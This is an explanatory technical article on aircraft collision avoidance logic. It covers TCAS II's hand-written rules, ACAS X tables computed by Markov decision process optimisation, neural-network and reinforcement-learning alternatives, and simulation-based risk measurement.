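# Machine-learned decision logic in collision avoidance and its verification

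## What collision avoidance logic does and why hand-written rules are being replaced

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether one will come dangerously close, and tells the pilot or autopilot how to avoid it. Its decision logic turns the tracks into instructions. Engineers wrote the logic for the system now on most airliners by hand, as a large collection of rules. Its successor looks up instructions in a table of numbers, which a computer calculated from statistical models of how aircraft and pilots behave. Researchers have also trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in less memory. Nobody wrote the newer logic line by line, so showing that it is safe requires a method other than reading rules.

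Collision avoidance is the last of three layers that keep aircraft apart. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, places airspace design and traffic flow planning in the outermost layer. For example, eastbound flights are given odd-numbered altitudes and westbound flights even ones. In the second layer, air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart by instructing pilots. Collision avoidance takes over when both layers have failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible crash. It works independently of the controller and all ground equipment, which protects it from their errors but also means that pilots can receive two contradictory instructions at once.

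The ownship is the aircraft carrying the system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. A traffic advisory only alerts the pilot to look for the intruder. A resolution advisory, from here on simply an advisory, gives the pilot a manoeuvre to fly, such as a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. Collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a survey by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be a real collision. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a risk ratio of 10% means that the system removes 90% of the risk.

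### How TCAS II picks an advisory

Airliners today use TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The United States required it after airliners collided with light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry it.

Its logic starts from the physicist John Morrel's 1956 idea of measuring danger in time, because a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a slow propeller aircraft at the same distance. The range to the intruder divided by the speed at which that range is shrinking gives tau, the time left until the two aircraft meet if neither changes course. When the system's own aircraft is between about 10,000 and 20,000 ft, an advisory becomes possible when tau falls below 30 seconds.

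Tau alone fails when two aircraft converge slowly. An intruder one nautical mile away and closing at 60 knots has a tau of 60 seconds, although a small turn could bring it alongside much sooner. TCAS II therefore squares a safety distance, divides the result by the range, and subtracts that from the range before dividing by the closing speed. At this altitude the safety distance is 0.8 nautical miles, so the reduced range is 0.36 nautical miles and the modified tau is about 22 seconds, low enough to pass the test. A second test requires the intruder to be within 600 ft vertically and likely to stay there, or on course to reach the ownship's altitude within a similar time limit.

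Once an intruder has passed both tests, TCAS II chooses an advisory in two steps. Katz and colleagues illustrate them with an example that requires 400 ft of vertical separation. (EUROCONTROL gives the same value for this altitude band; the requirement ranges from 300 ft near the ground to 700 ft at the top of the airspace.) The logic first projects a standard climb and a standard descent against the intruder's straight-line path. In the example the descent ends with the larger gap, so the advisory will be downward. The logic then projects four downward advisories of increasing strength: limit the climb to 500 ft per minute, do not climb, descend at 1,500 ft per minute, and descend at 2,500 ft per minute. It issues the weakest one that achieves 400 ft, to avoid disturbing the flight more than necessary. In the example this is the descent at 1,500 ft per minute. The current version, 7.1, no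 longer uses partial limits such as the 500 ft per minute one and tells the pilot to level off instead. Monitoring had found that some pilots responded to the old wording by increasing their vertical speed.

The real rules add many exceptions, including a strong bias against sending the ownship through the intruder's altitude. If both aircraft carry the system, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. The logic repeats its assessment every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its initial advice.

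For every first advisory, the logic projects the aircraft's path as if the pilot did nothing for five seconds and then accelerated at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reached the advised rate. A level aircraft flown this way descends roughly 590 ft in 30 seconds. Each further second of delay reduces the descent by 25 ft, so a pilot who takes ten seconds instead of five loses 125 ft, nearly a third of the separation required in the example.

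### The record of the rules, and their faults

The most widely cited figures for TCAS II come from simulation. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from an encounter model, a statistical model fitted to recorded US traffic. The risk ratio, which is the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with TCAS II divided by the risk without it, was 12.29% when the intruder lacked the system and 1.59% when both aircraft had it and both pilots responded.

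Those numbers depend heavily on how other aircraft behave, so the 8-fold figure reflects American traffic in 2008 as much as TCAS itself. When one of two equipped crews ignored its advisory, the ratio rose to 9.61%, and close to half of the remaining risk came from NMACs that would not have happened without TCAS. An older European encounter model gave a ratio of about 22% against an unequipped intruder, a four- to five-fold reduction in risk. Fewer aircraft in the European data fly level during encounters, and TCAS tracks climbing and descending intruders less accurately. The US results show the same effect, with a ratio of 10.8% against level intruders and 16.1% against the rest.

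Real traffic has become much safer over the same decades. Katz and colleagues put the mid-air collision rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Better radar, procedures and training contributed to this along with TCAS, and the accident record alone does not show how much each helped.

The most common complaint against the system is that it alerts too often. Michael Castle, an engineer advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimates that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts concern aircraft that are safely separated on purpose (Rosenkrans, 2014, *ACAS X*). Straight-line projection explains much of this. An aircraft climbing towards an assigned altitude 1,000 ft below another one looks like a threat until it levels off as planned. Crowded airspace around airports produces many more such cases, and pilots who get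 too many needless alerts may stop trusting the necessary ones.

A rarer fault contributed to the collision of a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, which killed 71 people. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.0, which advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The controller, unaware of either advisory, told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory, and a late instruction to the Boeing to climb might have prevented the collision. But the reversal rule did not work while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other in altitude, as they can when both are descending.

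The logic was only part of the cause, because people made the decisions that put the aircraft in that position. But European analysts had already found the weakness in the logic by modelling in 2000, according to Espindle and colleagues. Version 7.1 corrects it by checking whether the aircraft are still converging despite the advisory, and by allowing a reversal if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain. The standard for that version appeared in 2008, but Europe did not require it on all large aeroplanes until December 2015. EUROCONTROL counts eight more events of the same kind in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

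Such delays occur partly because the effects of changing a rule are hard to predict. Drumm (1996) describes an early case, in which the FAA had to mandate version 6.04a by the end of 1994 to correct a potential safety problem present in both earlier releases. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) report that the original justification for some rules had been lost, and that a recent repair to one part of the threat test had caused unexpected effects elsewhere.

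### Logic computed from models

Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers model aircraft motion, sensor error and pilot response instead of writing the rules by hand. Engineers would also decide how heavily to penalize an unnecessary alert relative to a collision. A computer would then find the logic with the lowest expected penalty. When traffic changed, engineers would update the models and run the computation again.

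The proposal had an acknowledged drawback. An engineer might not be able to understand the resulting logic by reading it, so confidence would have to come from the method that produced it. This loss is easy to overstate, since by Castle's account only a small group of people really understood TCAS II's rules, even though they are readable in principle.

The FAA has funded the new approach since 2009 under the name ACAS X. At its centre is the logic table, which holds a cost for each possible advisory in each situation. Once a second the system estimates where both aircraft are and how they are moving, looks up the costs and selects the cheapest option. In an example of Castle's, issuing no alert costs 0.8 and levelling off costs 0.1, so the pilot hears the instruction to level off. The family has several members, at different stages:

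| Variant | Intended for | Manoeuvres | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aeroplanes, as successor to TCAS II | Vertical | Standard since 2018; European approval since March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, as an option on Xa | Vertical | Same standard and approval as Xa |
| ACAS Xu | Larger unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | Standard since December 2020 |
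| ACAS sXu | Unmanned aircraft with a wingspan under 50 ft | Vertical and horizontal | US standard since December 2022 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft | Vertical and horizontal | Standard still unpublished when US investigators called for it in 2026 |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft, using only signals that others broadcast | Not settled | Possible future system |

ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, added ACAS X to its international standards in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, effective November 2022. A European Union (2025) regulation now lets operators of large turbine aeroplanes carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe.

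Interest in a helicopter version follows from the collision of a regional jet and a US Army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory, because TCAS does not issue them at low altitude, and the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts. Investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has asked the standards body RTCA to finish the Xr standard and the FAA to require the system on rotorcraft in the country's busiest airspace.

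### What "machine-learned" can mean

Writers apply the phrase to three quite different kinds of collision avoidance logic, and evidence about one often does not carry over to another.

ACAS X is machine-learned only in a weak sense. A computer optimises its logic using models informed by data, including encounter models built from months of radar recordings. People still choose the form of the models and the penalties used in the optimisation. The logic table is fixed in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same advisory. Standards bodies have adopted only this kind of machine-learned logic.

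The logic can also be a neural network that imitates an optimised table. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs here would be quantities such as the intruder's distance, direction and speed. These pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed operation, commonly replacing any negative sum with zero. The last layer gives one score for each advisory. To train the network, a program feeds it many entries from the table in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to bring its scores closer to the table's costs. The trained network takes up far less memory than the table but only approximates it, so in some situations its best-scoring advisory may differ from the table's.

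Deep reinforcement learning trains a network without a table to copy. A program flies the network through simulated encounters, penalises it for collisions and needless alerts, and adjusts its weights to reduce the penalties over many attempts. This avoids dividing the possible situations into a finite grid, which any table requires. According to Katz and colleagues, such methods are often brittle and in need of careful tuning before the logic is safe.

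Verification research has concentrated on the networks that imitate the tables, especially a set of 45 trained on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table (the "prototype networks" from here on). Other studies use HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance that borrow the general design of ACAS X. An error in any of these networks or systems may not be present in the standardised tables, which have a different development history.

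Verification can mean testing or proof. Testing runs the logic on a selection of cases and counts the failures. If a million independent simulated encounters pass without a near mid-air collision, the true rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, for encounters like those simulated. Testing cannot rule out a failure in an untested case, and there are infinitely many possible combinations of positions and speeds for two aircraft.

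A proof uses mathematical reasoning about the logic itself to cover every case within stated limits. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. A verification program either establishes that this property holds for the whole range of inputs or, if it doesn't, can produce a situation in which it fails. The guarantee covers only the stated property under its assumptions. A network that always advises the right direction can still leave too little room if it alerts late, and a proof that assumes the pilot reacts within five seconds does not cover a pilot who takes ten.

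## Computing the decision table by optimisation

The logic table in ACAS X is the solution to a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a decision that recurs every second. An MDP has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the costs of actions and outcomes. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, chosen to minimise the expected total cost.

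The vertical logic, which tells pilots to climb or descend, uses five state variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the advisory in force, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A table can hold only a finite number of entries, so engineers restrict each variable to a grid of values. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a development version whose grid has 31 relative altitudes, 25 values for each vertical rate, 41 times from 0 to 40 seconds, and 19 conditions of the advisory, for a total of about 15 million states.

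The actions are the advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means no advisory. Some advisories can only follow others, so a pilot never receives a climb at 2,500 ft per minute as the first instruction, for example. The transition probabilities cover uncertain events, such as whether the intruder will level off. The model gives the intruder a random vertical acceleration each second, most often close to zero.

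The designers express their priorities as costs. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) costs 1, a new alert 0.0025, a reversal 0.008 and a strengthening 0.009. One NMAC therefore counts as much as 400 new alerts. Each second without an advisory reduces the total cost by one billionth, just enough to make the system stop alerting once the danger has passed.

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, adds a horizontal logic with seven variables. These are the distance to the intruder, its bearing from the ownship's nose, the angle between the two headings, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five actions for this logic: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

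### Working backwards from the collision

Dynamic programming solves an MDP by starting at the end. When no time remains there is nothing left to decide: a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically and 0 if they are not. One second earlier, a program can work out the cost of each advisory from the costs it has just filled in. It then moves back another second, and so on. For advisory a in state s with k seconds left, the rule is the Bellman recursion:

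Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of being in state s′ a second later. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum runs over the advisories a′ available in each. Taking the minimum assumes that the logic will select the advisory with the lowest expected cost at every later step.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) point out in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that an encounter can unfold in more ways than there are particles in the universe. The recursion avoids listing them all by visiting each state once for each second, and a desktop computer of the time finished the calculation in about ten minutes.

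A small example is simple enough to work by hand. Let h be the ownship's height above the intruder, in whole steps. Each second, h drifts by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A climb advisory adds 1 to h and a descend advisory subtracts 1. The penalty is 1 for a collision, meaning h = 0 at time 0, and 0.1 for each second under an advisory.

One step before the end, at h = 0, the expected cost without an advisory is 0.5, because h stays at 0 with probability 1/2. A climb moves the ownship to h = 1, and only a drift of −1 brings it back to 0, so the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. A descent costs the same by symmetry. At h = 1, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.25, while a climb removes all the risk at a cost of 0.1. At h = 2, no drift can cause a collision in the time left, so doing nothing costs 0.

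The best costs one step out are thus 0.35 at h = 0, 0.1 at h = 1 or −1, and 0 further away. These feed the calculation for two steps out:

- At h = 0, waiting leads back to h = 0 half the time and to h = 1 or −1 otherwise. It costs ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.225.
- At h = 0, climbing leads to h = 0, 1 or 2. It costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.2375.
- At h = 1, waiting leads to h = 0, 1 or 2 and costs 0.1375.
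- At h = 1, climbing leads to h = 1, 2 or 3. It costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.125.

The full table, with the cheapest entry for each situation in bold, looks like this:

| h | No advisory, 1 step out | Climb, 1 step out | Descend, 1 step out | No advisory, 2 steps out | Climb, 2 steps out | Descend, 2 steps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0** | 0.1 | 0.35 | **0.025** | 0.1 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | **0.1** | 0.6 | 0.1375 | **0.125** | 0.325 |
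| 0 | 0.5 | **0.35** | **0.35** | **0.225** | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | **0.1** | 0.1375 | 0.325 | **0.125** |
| −2 | **0** | 0.35 | 0.1 | **0.025** | 0.2375 | 0.1 |

Two steps out, the logic alerts when the ownship is one step above or below the intruder but not when they are level, the most dangerous position, because waiting there has a lower expected total cost than climbing at once. Waiting at h = 0 ends in a collision 12.5% of the time, and climbing at once 6.25%. But waiting leads to exactly one step under an advisory, while climbing at once leads to 1.75 on average, because the ownship often has to keep climbing. Waiting therefore lowers the alert cost by 0.075 and raises the collision risk by 0.0625. Climbing at once would have the lower total cost if an advisory cost less than 1/12 (about 0.083) per step.

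Plots of a simplified aircraft model show the same gap. When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, the optimal logic delays its alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The penalty for an alert is much smaller in the aircraft models than in the example, but alerting early carries a risk that the example leaves out. If the ownship starts to climb and the intruder then climbs too, the pilot needs several seconds to reverse the manoeuvre. A short wait often reveals which direction is safe, and sometimes that no manoeuvre is necessary.

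### Folding the horizontal motion into time

The vertical state leaves out the aircraft's horizontal position and motion. Including them would take three more variables (range, relative speed and the direction of the relative motion), and each added variable multiplies the size of the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, found a way to keep these variables out of the table. Advisories to climb or descend control only the vertical motion, so the horizontal motion matters only because it determines when the two aircraft will be close.

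The method is exact under three assumptions. Horizontal motion must not depend on the advisory. The encounter must end when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, at a cost that depends only on the vertical situation. Until then, costs must depend only on the vertical situation and the advisory. A pilot who turns as well as climbs breaks these assumptions, so the method is an approximation in practice.

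The problem then splits into two parts. One program solves the vertical problem for every possible value of the time remaining, treating that time as known. Another calculates the probability of each value for each horizontal situation. In flight, the system weights the vertical costs by these probabilities and adds them up. The two sets of tables together take 500 MB, whereas a single table over all the variables would take more than 1 TB.

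Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos give an example in which the system estimated a probability of about 40% that the aircraft would not come within 500 ft of each other during the next 40 seconds. Descending had the lowest expected cost, at 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for climbing, so the system advised a descent. Three seconds later the intruder had steepened its own descent, and the system reversed its advisory to a climb. The aircraft passed 595 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II reversed from a climb to a descent, and the vertical separation was 44 ft.

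In a million simulated encounters, the optimised logic with a full distribution over the time had 2 NMACs and about 540,000 alerts. With a single straight-line estimate of the time, it had 1 NMAC and about 940,000 alerts, so the distribution mainly reduced alerts. TCAS II had 101 NMACs and about 995,000 alerts. The encounters came from the same simple random-motion model used in the optimisation, which favours the optimised logic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ask for tests on more realistic traffic.

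The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu keeps the horizontal variables and reduces the vertical motion to a single variable, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

### Looking up an advisory in flight

Aircraft rarely sit exactly on a grid point, so the system averages the costs at the surrounding points, giving more weight to the nearer ones. One step out in the example, halfway between h = 0 and h = 1, a climb has a cost of 0.225 and no advisory has a cost of 0.375. Advisories can't be averaged in this way because there is no useful midpoint between "climb" and "descend". This is one reason why the table stores a cost for every advisory and not just the name of the best one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that encounters with several intruders are another reason.

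The sensors are also imperfect. Some transponders report altitude only to the nearest 100 ft, and bearing measurements are often poor. The tracker in ACAS X supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each, whereas TCAS II works from a single best estimate. ACAS X looks up the cost of every advisory in each state, averages each advisory's costs weighted by probability, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. This method is called QMDP, after Q, the usual symbol for the value of an action.

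Suppose that in the example, one step out, h is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Issuing no advisory has a cost of 0.25 in both cases. A climb has a cost of 0.1 if the ownship is above the intruder and 0.6 if it is below, for an average of 0.35, and a descent has the same average. QMDP therefore issues no advisory. A system that used only the midpoint, h = 0, would calculate a cost of 0.5 for no advisory and 0.35 for a manoeuvre, so it would alert, with a 50% chance of choosing the wrong direction.

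QMDP ignores any uncertainty that lasts beyond the current decision, because the costs in the table assume that the exact state will be available at every later decision. At h = 0 with two steps left, for example, waiting (0.225) had a slightly lower cost than climbing (0.2375) because the logic could use the aircraft's observed drift before it had to act. If the sensors provide nothing new in that second, the logic must choose a manoeuvre without that information. The true costs are then 0.35 for waiting and 0.2625 for climbing at once, but QMDP would still wait. For the same reason, QMDP assigns no value to improving the system's information about the intruder.

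Fully accounting for sensor uncertainty requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which also plans for what the system will and will not know later. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed this in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* for unmanned aircraft whose sensors cannot locate the intruder precisely. However, existing methods that use a grid of states cannot handle so many variables, according to Bai, Hsu and colleagues in *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*. QMDP, which assumes that uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step, needs little more than a few table lookups. This assumption is often nearly true when new measurements arrive every second, and it is least accurate when altitude reports are coarse or missing.

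### Allowing for slow pilots

An MDP can include a range of pilot delays instead of the fixed five seconds that TCAS II assumes. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1-in-6 chance of starting each second, so the average delay is five seconds but some pilots take much longer. For later changes to the advisory, the chance is 1 in 4, which gives an average delay of three seconds.

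The two researchers used half a million encounters from a model of US traffic to compare a table optimised for pilots whose response times vary with one optimised for pilots who always take the same time to respond. The table for constant response times led to 5.8 NMACs per 100,000 encounters when response times were constant and 14.0 when they varied. The table for variable response times led to 5.9 and 7.2 respectively, but it alerted in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%. The extra alerts seem worthwhile, since radar recordings show that real pilots' response times vary considerably.

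During an advisory, the system estimates the probability that the pilot is following it and updates the estimate every second from the ownship's vertical rate. In one simulated encounter, the system estimated a 95% probability that the pilot was following a strengthened descent advisory ten seconds after the pilot had begun to respond. If the pilot does nothing, the costs shift to favour advisories that suit an aircraft still on its original path, without a special rule for this case.

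The pilot model also explains why some early plots show no advisory during the last five seconds before a collision. If the pilot always takes five seconds to respond, an alert that late cannot help and only adds a penalty. When the model allows faster responses, the logic issues alerts in those last seconds too.

### Costs added in flight

The costs in the table depend only on the current state and action. Some requirements also depend on earlier events, and storing those events as extra variables would make the table larger. ACAS X handles these requirements with online costs, which it adds to the table's costs during flight.

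Asmar and Kochenderfer list several costs. An infinite cost blocks all advisories once the aircraft descends below 900 ft, until it climbs back above 1,100 ft. The gap between the two altitudes stops the system from repeatedly switching on and off. Advisories for stronger descents have higher altitude limits. Another infinite cost blocks advisories for the first three seconds of a new track, while the tracker settles. Switching to a different advisory within ten seconds adds a cost of 0.025, or 0.05 if the switch is a reversal or an early "clear of conflict". Starting a new advisory within ten seconds of ending the last one also adds 0.05.

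These costs are large compared with the alert cost of 0.0025, so they can easily change the result, but the optimisation did not include them. A state may have a high value in the table because the logic could reverse from there, even though an online cost will make that reversal almost impossible. The deployed logic is therefore not the exact optimum of any single model, and engineers have to test the table and the added costs together.

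### Coordinating two equipped aircraft

ACAS X coordinates with other equipped aircraft through the same messages as TCAS II, because the two systems will operate in the same airspace for years. The aircraft that first chooses a direction tells the other not to choose the same one, so an aircraft that chooses to climb sends the message "do not climb". If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other must reverse. ACAS X applies the restriction it receives by adding an infinite cost to every incompatible advisory.

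The optimisation treats each intruder as unequipped, and coordination comes entirely from online costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested how much these costs matter by simulating 500,000 encounters twice, swapping which aircraft had priority the second time. In the table below, each row of ACAS X results includes the measures in the rows above it.

| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio | Encounters with an alert |
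|---|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 4.92% | 28.4% |
| With restrictions on incompatible advisories | 1.07% | 28.4% |
| With the priority aircraft also respecting a first choice by the other | 0.59% | 28.4% |
| With all other online costs | 0.33% | 28.4% |
| TCAS II | 0.88% | 53.2% |

The optimised table on its own was more than five times as risky as TCAS II here, so much of the final advantage in safety came from rules that people added. (The TCAS II figure is lower than the 1.59% that Espindle and colleagues found in a separate simulation, so the rows are comparable only with each other.)

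One of the added costs stops the priority aircraft from reversing for ten seconds after it receives a conflicting message, if the intruder is within 200 ft vertically. In an example encounter, this restriction increased the final vertical separation from 35 ft to 385 ft. Without it, the priority aircraft reversed before its tracker could detect that the other aircraft had begun to manoeuvre.

The same restriction increases the risk when the other crew ignores its advisory, as happened over Überlingen. When the aircraft without priority did not respond, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 2.89% with the restriction and 2.49% without it, compared with 5.14% for TCAS II. When the priority aircraft did not respond, the ratios were 3.80% for ACAS X and 7.43% for TCAS II. ACAS X was also proportionally more sensitive to delay. When the priority aircraft's pilot took seven seconds instead of five to respond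 to the first advisory, and five instead of three for later ones, the risk ratio more than doubled to 0.74% for ACAS X and rose by about 40% to 1.25% for TCAS II.

Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. One aircraft can always climb while the other descends, but the right pair of turns depends on how the aircraft meet. If they meet head-on, both should turn right or both should turn left, whereas if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best message to send is less obvious. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu has a separate table for coordinating turns, which engineers compute by solving another MDP whose actions are the possible messages.

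### Several intruders at once

A table for two intruders would need at least three more variables, and one for three intruders another three. ACAS X avoids this by looking up the costs for each intruder as if it were alone and then combining them. Asmar and Kochenderfer compare two ways to combine costs, with an invented example:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
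| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Larger of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

In an example with two intruders, adding the two costs of each action favours a climb, which is ideal for avoiding intruder 2 but has a high cost for intruder 1. Comparing actions by the larger of their two costs favours a descent, which is tolerable for both. Addition can also delay an alert because it counts the cost of alerting twice, although the pilot hears only one alert. ACAS X uses the larger cost. In simulations with two unequipped intruders, the choice made little difference. The risk ratio was 10.4% with the larger cost and 10.3% with the sum, compared with 13.0% for TCAS II.

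Neither method can alert before one of the single-intruder tables would. This is a weakness when the ownship is between an aircraft above and another below, because it may need to start manoeuvring early to pass clear of both. The single-intruder tables also have no instruction to fly level between two threats, so engineers added one by hand. It limits the vertical rate to 250 ft per minute up or down. They then had to restrict its use. For example, the system may not issue it within 150 ft vertically of an unequipped intruder, since flying level would keep the ownship in danger.

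In encounters between two equipped aircraft and one unequipped aircraft, this version of ACAS X had a lower overall risk than TCAS II, but it caused 43% more NMACs that would not have happened without a collision avoidance system. Many of these occurred when one equipped aircraft manoeuvred away from the other and towards the unequipped one.

### What people still decide

The computer works out exactly when to alert and which advisory to issue, but only after people have defined the problem. They choose the state variables, the grid, the available advisories, the order in which these may follow one another, and the assumed behaviour of pilots and intruders. They also set the costs and revise them repeatedly after simulation. The objectives behind these costs come from system experts and operational users, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015).

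An omission from the model affects the resulting logic. In 2012 a development version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, although it issued far fewer overall. The model did not include such approaches, so the optimisation treated an aircraft lining up with the neighbouring runway as one that might turn in any direction. Researchers were still studying how to adapt the logic to these approaches, and Kochenderfer and colleagues thought it might require additional information from the other aircraft.

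### Learning the logic without a table

If the problem is split into a vertical and a horizontal table, neither can be used to plan a combined manoeuvre such as a climbing turn. A single table for all three dimensions would need terabytes of memory. A network trained by deep reinforcement learning needs no table, so it can cover all three dimensions at once.

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed much of ACAS X. Their network takes 25 measurements and scores nine actions, which combine climb, descend or neither with left, right or neither. A simulator flies it through encounters, about 40% of which would end in an NMAC if the ownship did nothing. The training program moves the score of each action taken towards the immediate reward or penalty plus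 the best score in the next state. This is the same Bellman relation, applied to sampled encounters instead of every state in a grid.

The network performed worse than ACAS Xu on all three measures. An automated search for better penalties cut its NMAC rate by 61%, but the rate was still about 2.4 times that of ACAS Xu. The network alerted in 21.6% of encounters, against 19.5% for ACAS Xu, and reversed in 0.47%, against 0.29%. The final test used the same encounters as the search, so these results probably overstate the network's performance.

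A more serious difficulty was that training gave inconsistent results. Each run starts from random weights and samples its encounters at random. With one set of penalties, three runs produced networks that alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. With another, two of the three networks alerted in almost every encounter. Cone and colleagues worked around this problem, without solving it, by training three networks for each set of penalties, keeping the best, and rejecting penalties that gave unstable results. Dynamic programming on the same model, by contrast, gives the same table every time.

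The network was also slow, taking about 41 times as long as the tables per update in simulation. Faster processor instructions and temporarily removing a look-ahead function reduced this to 11 times. The network also sometimes started with a combined turn and descent where designers would prefer to try a single manoeuvre first.

These results come from one algorithm and one network design, so they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) gave a network a smaller task in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it to correct the output of an existing collision avoidance method in crowded airspace, and they report more efficient flight with a high level of safety.

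More recent work addresses related tasks. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from a concept project for a Turkish jet trainer, covers avoiding terrain instead of other aircraft. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to keep small drones apart before last-minute avoidance becomes necessary. Its results are averages over training runs from five random starting points, which took about 140 hours in total. Averages are a fair way to judge a training method, but an aircraft flies a single network, which may perform worse than the average.

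Engineers can check a network that imitates a logic table against the table, entry by entry. If the network was instead trained directly in simulation, they have no independent list of the advisories it should have given, though they can still measure how often it fails and try to prove particular properties of it.

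## Measuring collision risk and tuning the costs

Dynamic programming finds the logic with the lowest expected cost under its own model of aircraft and pilots, but it cannot show how often that logic would fail in real traffic. Engineers estimate this by running the logic through millions of simulated encounters and counting the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Then they adjust the costs, compute a new logic table and count again. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated encounters are realistic, so engineers start with radar recordings.

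### From radar tracks to an encounter model

Dangerous encounters are too rare to build a test set from recordings alone. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), analysts searched 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries and found only 22,876 encounters close enough to inform their safety model. They fitted a statistical model to these encounters and used it to generate 9 million new ones.

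The US models used for ACAS X are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers build such a model by finding pairs of aircraft that came close to each other and extracting variables such as altitude, speed and vertical rate. These variables depend on one another. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a program that sampled altitude and speed independently would produce many implausible flights.

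A Bayesian network represents these dependencies as a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. Algorithms can choose the arrows from the data, and the probabilities are calculated from counts in the recordings.

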